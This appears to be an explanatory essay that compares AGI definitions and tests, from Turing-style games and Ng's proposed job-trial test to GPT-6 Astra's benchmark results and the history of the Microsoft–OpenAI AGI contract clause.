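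Nilsson intended his employment test, which counts the jobs a machine can do, to replace the Turing test. He later added that employers need not actually give machines the jobs, partly because many of the jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested turning the idea into a list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner as well as financial examiner and computer programmer, so his test covers physical work that Ng's leaves out.

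The coffee test is almost entirely physical, so a robot could pass it and still be very bad at bookkeeping. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Goertzel and colleagues made this a test in 2012. The robot has to find the machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cupboard. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* treats the coffee test as a special case of the employment test. In 2024 Figure AI showed a humanoid robot working a coffee machine after learning from videos, but the demonstration left out the hard part, which is the unfamiliar house.

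In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and judging it purely on whether it could turn that into $1 million. A system could pass by luck, though. A fair bet that multiplies the stake by ten wins one time in ten, so if 100 useless systems each staked everything on such a bet, about ten would pass.

Ng's test lets the judge try anything, as Turing's does, and takes its subject matter from Nilsson, but it doesn't require the machine to deceive the judge. Recent Turing tests suggest Ng was right to drop that requirement.

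### What judges reward when they try to spot the machine

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested language models in the three-player game under controlled conditions. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants, who each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system on a split screen, and then said which was the person. Some models received only brief instructions, while others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

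These are the shares of games, out of 1,023 in total, in which interrogators took the machine for the human:

| System | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

A score of 50 per cent means interrogators did no better than guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored 73 per cent overall, so interrogators picked it as the human far more often than the real human. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a replication in which every game lasted 15 minutes. GPT-5 scored 59 per cent in the replication, Llama 56 and ELIZA 17.

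The persona doubled GPT-4.5's overall score, from 36 to 73 per cent, presumably without making it more intelligent. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude and they thought an AI would not be. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human, so a machine has to hide what it knows to pass, which would be a fault in a call centre operator. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

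Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They ran the game in person at a New Zealand university, with no time limit, and interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. They also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16 of 37. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed badly by Turing's own comparison, which was whether interrogators are wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

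Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. This seems doubtful, because Jones and Bergen's models also passed at 15 minutes, and the median interrogator in New Zealand needed only about 12 to identify the machine. The instructions probably mattered more. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, to answer "in formal language", whereas the replies that worked in San Diego used slang. A result that depends so heavily on the style of the replies is a poor guide to whether a machine is AGI. Not every new model has taken the test, either. When AGI Society compared Astra with the historical tests, its entry for the imitation game was "Prior GPT evidence".

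### The rules Ng leaves out

Anyone who wanted to run the Turing-AGI Test next month would have to invent most of its rules.

Read literally, Ng's rule passes any machine that does "the work task" as well as a skilled human, so one job is enough. A machine that matched a good call-centre operator would then be AGI, which he surely doesn't mean. If judges choose the jobs, some will choose jobs they know and others will choose jobs they have heard machines are bad at. It would be fairer to draw jobs at random from an official list of occupations, weighted towards common ones, and only then ask a judge to design a trial for each. The organisers would still have to decide whether a machine can fail some jobs completely and still pass. MIRI noted that the employment test is a bit unfair in this respect, because probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

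People also disagree about which humans should set the standard for AGI, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes, and Ng's phrase "skilled professional" doesn't settle it. His call-centre example begins with training. A human who has answered phones for ten years doesn't need it, so the test would compare an AI beginner with a human veteran. If the human is instead a skilled accountant who has never worked in a call centre, both subjects are new to the job, and the test compares how well they learn. The second version comes closer to testing whether AGI could take up a new job as a new employee does, but it would set a much lower standard of work.

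Three days may also be too short. People who have learned the filing system by Wednesday usually still know it the following week, but a machine with poor long-term memory might do well for three days and then get steadily worse. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that tests designed for people take such basic features of human intelligence for granted.

Judges need to know the job, so former supervisors would be an obvious choice. It is less clear how much they should know about AI. Turing said in 1952 that the jury in his game should not be experts on machines. But Jones and Bergen's most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or used known tricks for breaking language models, and few people thought of doing so. A judge who knows these tricks could fill three days with traps that no employer would set, while one who doesn't could miss a serious weakness. One remedy is to have each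 judge hand in the plan before learning who will carry it out, and to give the same plan to a professional and the machine, so that neither is marked down for a trap that catches both.

Ng doesn't say whether judges should know which subject is the machine. If they know, they may mark it down out of prejudice or mark it up because it impresses them. Hiding the machine's identity is difficult, because it may finish a day's paperwork in four minutes and callers may recognise a synthetic voice. If the rules reward a good disguise, developers will add hesitations and typing errors, and the test will reward deception as the Loebner Prize did. It seems better to divide the judge's work between two people. One runs the trial and may know which subject is the machine. The other grades only the finished work or a transcript of the calls, and receives it at the same time whether a person or the machine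 produced it. The grader can also guess which work came from the machine. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

The simplest grading rule is to pass any work that an employer would accept, but experts often disagree about that, as they did on GDPval. Random grading errors help a machine that is worse than professionals, because they narrow the measured gap. Suppose professionals succeed in 80 per cent of trials and the machine in 68 per cent, but graders get 15 per cent of their verdicts wrong. The recorded rates will be about 71 and 63 per cent. The errors shrink the gap from 12 points to about 8, and completely random verdicts would eliminate it.

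Jones and Bergen included ELIZA because they faced the same danger in their test, which a machine passes when people can't tell it from a human. The Turing-AGI Test needs an equivalent, such as an old chatbot or a person with no training for the job. Graders should fail the work of this chatbot or person far more often than a professional's. If they don't, passing the test is very weak evidence of a machine's ability.

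### How many trials would it take?

Suppose 20 professionals and 20 runs of the machine each get a three-day trial, and 16 of the professionals succeed but only 12 of the runs do. Statisticians would not call this difference significant, because a gap that size could be due to chance. A company might then announce that its system performs as well as professionals, but the lack of a significant difference in such a small test is weak evidence for that claim.

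Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheap new drug is as good as an established one. They first choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would tolerate, and then require evidence that the new drug falls short by less than that. They call this a non-inferiority trial. If professionals and the machine both really succeed 80 per cent of the time, the number of trials each group needs is approximately:

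trials per group = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ margin²

The value 1.645 gives a machine that is worse than the professionals by the full margin at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The value 0.842 gives a machine that is as good as the professionals an 80 per cent chance of passing. The term in the second brackets measures how much the results vary by luck. The test needs about 792 trials per group for a margin of 5 percentage points and about 198 for a margin of 10 points, because doubling the margin divides the number of trials by four.

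The table converts this into days of human work, on the assumption that every trial lasts three days and keeps one judge busy throughout, whether the subject is a person or a machine.

| Margin | Trials per group | Professionals' days | Judges' days | Total person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 792 | 2,376 | 4,752 | 7,128 |
| 10 points | 198 | 594 | 1,188 | 1,782 |

At 220 working days a year, the stricter test would take about 32 years of human labour and the looser one about eight. If each day cost $400 (an invented figure), the tests would cost roughly $2.9 million and $700,000. A large AI company could easily afford either, but an independent body without a rich sponsor might not be able to afford the stricter one.

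These numbers are also optimistic. With 80 per cent power, one in five machines that truly match professionals would fail by chance. Reducing that to one in ten takes about 1,097 trials per group. If the machine's true success rate is 78 per cent, slightly below the professionals' but well within the 5-point margin, it needs about 2,278 trials per group to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. That is reasonable for 792 different professionals, but the machine is one system and may fail the same job in the same way every time. The organisers would learn almost nothing about its bookkeeping from 792 trials in call centres. Spreading the trials over many jobs helps, but the machine could still do well on average while always failing some jobs. The organisers should therefore publish results by type of job, even though each type will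 have too few trials for a firm conclusion.

### Judges or a fixed benchmark?

Ng's main objection to reusing one set of work tasks, which would reduce these costs, is that AI teams tune their models, at least indirectly, to tasks that are fixed and published in advance. He also objects that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. Jones and Bergen similarly value the Turing test because interrogators can pursue any weakness they notice, whereas a high score on a fixed benchmark may reflect memorisation.

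*The Batch: Turing-AGI Test*, a post on the forum of Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, seems to be the only published reply to Ng, and it raises a doubt about this advantage. It calls the idea of a judge-led test brilliant but questions whether a test designed by people can ever be novel enough to avoid relying on known patterns. It probably can't, but Ng's test doesn't need to be that novel. Most jobs consist largely of known patterns, and a professional who relies on them isn't cheating. Novelty matters for Chollet's kind of test, which measures how someone copes with the unfamiliar. Ng's test only requires that the machine's developers not know which job is coming or what will happen in it.

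This kind of secrecy doesn't last, however. A commercial model normally runs on its maker's computers, so the company could see each task as the judge sets it. If judges reused their plans, the test would soon become, in effect, a fixed benchmark. A company could also study the judges' habits by hiring former judges.

Fixed benchmarks are much easier to repeat. Anyone with the tasks, the harness and the model can rerun the test under the same conditions, while a new panel of judges may set harder work or grade it more strictly. The choice of judges can matter a lot. Undergraduates took Llama with the persona for the human in 45 per cent of games and online participants did so in 65 per cent, although both groups played by the same rules. Comparing the machine with professionals, as Ng's test does, corrects for some of this variation. If the professionals succeed in 80 per cent of trials one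 year and 65 per cent the next, the work or the grading has probably become harder, and how far the machine falls short of them is a better guide than its raw score. But this works only if new professionals take part each time, so the organisers can't save money by reusing last year's human results.

The makers of a fixed benchmark can pay their human participants once. Testing each new model then costs little more than the computing, which was about $19,000 for Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3. Organisers of the Turing-AGI Test could narrow the difference in cost by testing several systems together. With a 10-point margin, five separate tests would take 8,910 person-days, compared with 4,158 if the systems shared one group of professionals. All five would have to take the test at the same time, before any of the companies could train on the plans.

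## Do the definitions agree about the same AI system?

OpenAI and outside testers have published GPT-6 Astra's results on many tests, enough to see whether the definitions agree about this system. Nobody appears to have given it the test Ng proposes, which is several days of work under a judge.

### What Astra has been tested on

On 10 September 2026, a week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra's public results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. The older tests include the imitation game, IQ-style testing, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the robot student test, in which a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree. The society also lists newer benchmarks and some measures from related fields, such as Atari games and the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars.

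Astra came close to full marks on two of these. It scored up to 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Its other scores leave much more room for improvement:

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional assignments with several steps | 59.3% |
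| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working with typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Very hard academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating a whole workflow | 41.4% |

None of these five has an agreed pass mark for AGI, so Astra can't be said to have failed them. A score of 41.4 per cent means that a firm can't yet leave its workflows to Astra unsupervised, but it doesn't show how a human office worker would have done.

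The society relies on evidence from earlier OpenAI models for the Lovelace Test, as it does for the imitation game. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something its designers can't explain from its design. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed the test in 2001, when the makers of a program could usually explain what it did. The developers of a language model can't trace most of its sentences back to its design, so on a loose reading almost any output would pass, regardless of quality.

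The society also says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. The physical tests are the obvious gap, since Astra is software and its launch results include nothing like making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalize and verify it. The result therefore shouldn't be counted as Astra's. AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several.

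### One model, two scores

Even a score that does belong to Astra can depend on the harness, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. The harness sends the model a picture of the game, the model reasons and chooses a move, and the harness sends the next picture. The harness also determines what earlier information the model can still see when the next picture arrives.

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes Astra writes between moves. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the hidden reasoning behind earlier moves and condenses long sessions so that the model can keep going. Business Standard says the standard harness strips out Astra's memory after every move, which is a slight overstatement, since the notes are kept.

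OpenAI lets users set how hard the model reasons before it answers, and ARC Prize tried every setting with both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better on the lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than on the highest without it. Keeping its earlier reasoning evidently helped far more than reasoning harder about each move. The adapter runs also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with about $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard runs, presumably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work things out again.

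The 99.9 per cent score is the best of six adapter scores that differ by about three points. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports it alongside the finding that Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize took the 96 per cent figure from a different run, at maximum effort, which scored 98.6 per cent. The difference is trivial here, but combining the best numbers from different runs could be very misleading on a test where the runs differ more.

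Live Science also reports a warning that Astra's record scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization". That doesn't fit ARC Prize's account, in which the two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. There is better support for the other complaint, that the adapter is a poor basis for comparing Astra with a rival because it uses features OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness for such comparisons and plans to publish both scores from now on.

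Neither harness quite matches the conditions for people. The standard harness gave Astra a notepad, which the human players didn't have, but it didn't preserve Astra's memory, while the players could remember their earlier moves. The adapter is fairer on memory, and it's hard to see why a test of general intelligence should take away the system's memory if the product keeps it.

But then the 99.9 per cent score belongs to Astra together with OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize similarly treats the results from a third harness, PRO-LONG, as the combined performance of the model and its tools. PRO-LONG let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. Anyone who claims that "the model" beats people at ARC-AGI-3 should therefore name the harness and the effort setting. A company that uses Astra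 through software that discards the hidden reasoning may be using something closer to the system that scored 62.7 per cent.

ARC Prize called Astra a step change but not AGI, in keeping with its earlier caution. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Astra fell well short of solving them all that way, so it is not AGI by this condition.

On launch day, Marcus (2026) also denied in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI, though he was delighted by how Astra succeeded. Astra's notes recorded objects and rules in a compact, code-like shorthand, much like the symbolic world models he has urged AI companies to build for nearly a decade. He considers the robustness of this ability the key unknown, and he expects plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

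### Judging the definitions

If the same system can qualify under one definition and not under another, it would help to know which definitions are fit for settling the question. In June 2026 J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, proposed a way to find out. His framework, DAF-AGI, appears in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. It does not ask which definition is true. It asks how well each one would serve people who have to agree on a public verdict, and marks it low, partial or high on five criteria:

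1. **Operationalizability.** Can people turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome?
2. **Generality.** Does it require breadth, either across domains fixed in advance or in conditions the system was not prepared for?
3. **Explicitness on autonomy.** Does it say whether the system must set its own goals? Either answer earns a high mark, but silence does not.
4. **Reference standard.** Does it say precisely whom or what the system has to match?
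5. **Procedural stability.** Will the rule mean the same thing in a few years, and will old results still be comparable?

The auditor then examines who controls the definition, recording who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change it and on what terms. The auditor describes these arrangements but doesn't give them a mark. Aguilera Briones thinks the public should know when a definition's author has a financial interest, but doesn't think that interest makes the definition false. OpenAI, for example, wrote the Charter's definition and can revise it internally without disclosure. ARC Prize has public versions and disclosed prize money, but its benchmark's authors still control the tasks.

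Aguilera Briones sorts definitions into five families by what they measure, and adds a sixth position that refuses to set a threshold at all. He marks one example of each:

| Family | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Paid work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
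| Grid of levels (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human-ability profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| No threshold | Low | – | – | – | – |

No family of definitions gets a high mark for stability. Chollet's loses marks because each new version of ARC-AGI is harder than the last, so scores on different versions aren't comparable.

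Chollet's family of definitions also gets a high mark for operationalizability, which looks too generous because ARC Prize's tests can rule out AGI but can't confirm it, even with a near-perfect score like Astra's.

### Putting a claim on trial

Aguilera Briones tried out the framework on the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He reconstructed the claim from several years of public debate and doesn't attribute the exact wording to anyone.

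The claim could be certified only under the first family of definitions, and only if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough and the systems do beat the adult on them. It remained undecided under the paid-work family because nobody had shown that AI could replace human labour on a broad scale. Google DeepMind had rated the systems it assessed as "Emerging" on its grid, below the level the claim needs. The claim could not be certified under the human-ability profile because of gaps in abilities such as long-term memory, or under the learning-efficiency family because the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition had solved only about 24 per cent of the private puzzles. The sixth position rejects a yes-or-no answer.

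The trial also found that the claim's phrase "a well-educated adult" resembles the standard used by Hendrycks and colleagues, although their standard covers every domain in the profile and the claim requires only "many" tasks. A system that beat graduates at 60 tests of law, chemistry and translation but couldn't remember what anyone told it the day before would easily meet the claim's standard but fail the Hendrycks standard.

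Someone who believes AGI has arrived can reply that the stricter definitions are unreasonable, because a system that already does most of what an educated adult gets paid for shouldn't also have to solve odd puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument, but it is an argument for choosing a different definition. He wants people to make it openly and disclose what they stand to gain.

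The framework makes it easier to see where a claim is vague, but its marks are weak evidence so far because one person chose the definitions, grouped them, marked them, wrote the claim and conducted the trial. He regrouped the families to see whether the conflict would disappear, and it didn't, but he designed the second grouping too. He says independent people need to apply the framework and compare their marks.

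The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, so the trial doesn't directly assess Astra. The 24 per cent figure came from an older benchmark and much weaker systems. Assessing Astra would require repeating the whole trial with current results, and at least the learning-efficiency part would be much harder to decide.

### The case that AGI arrived before Astra

Some academics had concluded even before Astra that AI had human-level intelligence. In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published a comment in *Nature* called *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, meaning that a system has to be more than superficially competent in many areas.

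They argue largely by rejecting requirements that they think people add without good reason. In their view, a generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect, because people make mistakes, or do everything, because no person can. It also doesn't have to resemble a human, since we could recognise intelligence in an alien, or be superintelligent, since then no human would qualify.

We can't look inside other people's minds, so we judge their intelligence by what they say and do. Chen and colleagues see no reason to judge machines differently. By early 2026 language models could hold a conversation, pass school exams, solve olympiad maths problems, write complex code and help with research. Chen and colleagues think this is ample evidence of intelligence. They reject the objection that the models have no body, because a person who communicated only through text would still be intelligent.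 They also reject the objection that the models learn inefficiently, because taking longer to acquire an ability doesn't make it less real.

Agüera y Arcas reaches the same verdict by arguing from language. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader range of abilities. People are different, because brain damage can take away someone's speech and leave them able to do mathematics or play chess. But he sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in the models, so people can ask them for an open-ended set of things.

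Critics of the *Nature* comment criticized its definition of intelligence. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, a blog post from the following weeks, recommends the philosopher Edward Feser's essay *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* and credits him with showing that the academics' loose definition is inadequate. Philosophers have long argued that a system could give all the right answers without understanding any of them, and if that's possible, evidence from behaviour can't prove intelligence. This may be a good reason to doubt that the models have minds, but it doesn't help anyone design a test of AGI, because every test described so far measures behaviour.

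A more practical objection is that the definition doesn't specify how much is "sufficient". Two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether the chatbots of 2020 met it, with no way to settle the question from the definition itself. It would probably rate about the same as the first family on Aguilera Briones's criteria, because it sets neither a list of tasks nor a score.

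GPT-5, for example, scores zero for memory storage on the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues. Chen and colleagues can correctly answer that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, but few employers would hire that person for a job that takes months to learn. Whether such a gap disqualifies a machine from being called AGI depends on what the term is used for.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

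A simple way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to ask whether the sides would predict different results from the same experiment.

Walsh and a confident believer in Astra would disagree about what it can do, which is a question of fact. Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Someone could test this by giving 200 such tasks to Astra and to some eight-year-olds. Marcus's doubt about open-ended work is also factual. So is Goertzel's impression, after using Astra, that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and lacks a creative spark. "Creative spark" would need a clearer definition before anyone could test for it.

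More testing won't resolve the disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Bach. They could predict the same score on every test and still disagree about whether the system is AGI, because one cares about the range of things it can do and the other about how much data it needed.

Many public arguments mix disputes about the word with disputes about the facts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that AGI is here and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. It singles out Marcus, who helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but answered Huang with ten much harder tasks from a bet. This is a fair complaint about the word. But Marcus also makes a factual claim, reported in Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), that Astra falls short of conventional definitions because nobody has shown that its abilities are general.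 Nobody appears to have published a score for Astra under the definition he helped write, so both sides are guessing about whether it meets that one.

Some definitions could not be tested on Astra even in principle. Bauschard, whose own verdict is "proto-AGI", describes a thought experiment by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1910 to see whether it comes up with general relativity. Astra's training data already includes general relativity, so a tester would need to train a different model. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, also sees invention as the major remaining gap, and the next version of its benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, will focus on it.

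The verdicts below apply to the Astra that OpenAI released in September 2026, not to its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. "Untested" means no published result settles the matter.

| Definition or test | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks | Near-perfect on research-level mathematics, strong on much else | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
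| Sufficient breadth and depth (Chen and colleagues) | They had already counted weaker models | Yes |
| Open-ended ability through language (Agüera y Arcas) | He had already counted weaker models | Yes |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | 62.7% with the standard harness, 99.9% with the adapter | No with the standard harness; untested beyond small games with the adapter |
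| Full marks on the human-ability profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Published scores stop at GPT-5 | Untested |
| "Competent" on Google DeepMind's grid | Published placement covers much older models | Untested |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | 41.4% to 72.6% on three tests of computer and office work, with no comparison across occupations | Untested |
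| Imitation game | Results from earlier GPT models only | Untested |
| Turing-AGI Test (Ng) | None | Untested |
| Coffee test | None, and it would need a robot | Untested |
| General relativity from the knowledge of 1910 (Hassabis) | None possible, because Astra knows later physics | Untested |
| What most people expect of AGI | No representative survey | Untested |

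## What happened when contracts, forecasts and laws needed a definition?

Researchers can list a system's AGI status as "untested" for years, but from 2019 to 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract under which money depended on whether a system was AGI. The companies changed how that would be decided, and later removed the condition.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its computing costs. Willison (2026) traces the companies' public wording from that phrase onwards in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The 36-page contract became public much later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's Charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was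 just revealed* (2026).

OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built AGI, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. OpenAI said that the system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". On that wording, Microsoft would have kept access to the earlier models and been denied only the new one. Press reports usually describe a bigger loss. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, for example, says OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology. It also says the clause was meant to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up solely with one profit-driven company.

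*OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025) reports that some Microsoft executives objected in 2019 that the clause was arbitrary and unenforceable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, accepted it because the company was far behind in AI. The executives had a point, because OpenAI's board would apply a definition that specified no comparison group or list of jobs, and Microsoft would bear the consequences.

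In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the companies added a second concept, "Sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. The Information, a news site that saw documents OpenAI had given to investors, put the total at about $100 billion. Microsoft had to approve the method for working out whether the AI could earn that much.

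The claim that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as $100 billion in profit comes from this. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* says a model would count once it "generates" the money, and notes that OpenAI was expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024. But Willison quotes The Information as referring to systems with "the ability to generate" the profits, and The Decoder also says that OpenAI didn't need to earn them. A company could therefore have met the condition while making heavy losses, if its board had a convincing forecast of the profits.

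A profit forecast is a poor test of AGI, because profit depends on much more than the system's abilities. If only OpenAI had a system that could replace most accountants, it could charge nearly as much as accountants do. If five companies had equally good systems, competition might push the price down to little more than the cost of computing. The system would have the same abilities in both cases but might count as AGI only in the first. A system that could only design drugs could also qualify if the drugs were very profitable.

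The profit target was also set to rise. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* describes a Microsoft memo of January 2023 that put the company's target return at $92 billion, rising by 20 per cent a year from 2025, on top of inflation. Even without inflation, four increases would raise it to about $191 billion. If the AGI condition followed this target, as The Decoder's account implies, a system that qualified in 2024 might have fallen far short in 2028.

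By mid-2025 Altman was suggesting that AGI was close, while Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and said the real test would be 10 per cent annual growth in the world economy. Altman's company stood to gain from a declaration and Nadella's stood to lose, so the two chief executives' views were weak evidence about the technology. Jin reports that Microsoft wanted to remove the clause or keep its access after AGI. Another idea was to replace the term AGI with artificial superintelligence, which would have postponed the dispute without making the term clearer.

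### The expert panel and the end of the clause

The companies announced a compromise in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Six months later they removed AGI from the deal. The terms below come mainly from the two announcements, OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026):

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides on AGI** | OpenAI declares it, and the panel verifies | Nobody |
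| **Microsoft's licence to models and products** | To 2032, including models built after AGI | To 2032 |
| **Exclusivity** | Until AGI | None |
| **Microsoft's rights to research methods** | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | OpenAI winds down transfers, except what Microsoft needs to sell products |
| **OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft** | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030, with a total cap |

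The October terms had already made the panel's verdict less important, because Microsoft would keep its access to the models either way. But a lot of money still depended on the verdict. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, so if OpenAI earned $50 billion in a year (an invented figure), a verdict one year too early would have cost Microsoft about $10 billion.

The panel could protect Microsoft from a premature declaration, but as the companies described the process, only a declaration by OpenAI would start it. OpenAI had good reason to make one because it would gain if the panel agreed, while Microsoft was better off if the panel was never asked, so the arrangement was less one-sided than it sounds. The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain how the companies would choose them, what evidence they would see or which definition they would apply. In a joint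 statement in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the definition and the process were unchanged, but again did not give either.

The immediate reason for the April renegotiation was cloud sales, not a disagreement about AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft thought this might break their contract. Microsoft also used the talks to get rid of the AGI risk. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*. OpenAI's payments would now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, points out that OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

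Nobody ever used the clause, so we can't tell from this case whether a board or a panel would have reached a sensible verdict. But a disputed term can be expensive long before anyone has to apply it, and Microsoft gave up something valuable partly to be free of the uncertainty. Both companies also had reason to favour whichever definition made them more money. Dates and a cap on payments are much easier to enforce, but they don't serve the clause's purpose. Under the April terms, Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 however powerful the models become. Its competitors can now get licences too, which at least makes it less likely that only one company will have the technology.

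A second contract may have had a similar condition. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the money might depend on a stock-market listing or on AGI. One of the milestones is blacked out in the public filing, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*. Altman said at the time, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," though this doesn't quite rule out a payment that starts when AGI is reached.

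PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon had paid in full by the end of July without giving a reason, and that OpenAI had not gone public. According to GeekWire, Amazon was free to buy the remaining shares whenever it liked, so the payment does not show that the companies had secretly agreed that AGI had arrived.

### Forecasts that depend on a list of tests

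Forecasters have a problem similar to that of the parties to a contract. If they ask when AGI will arrive, they need a resolution rule, which determines when the question closes and who was right.

Metaculus, a website where people make and compare forecasts, has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general" AI will be announced. A single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal
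- score at least 90 per cent on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

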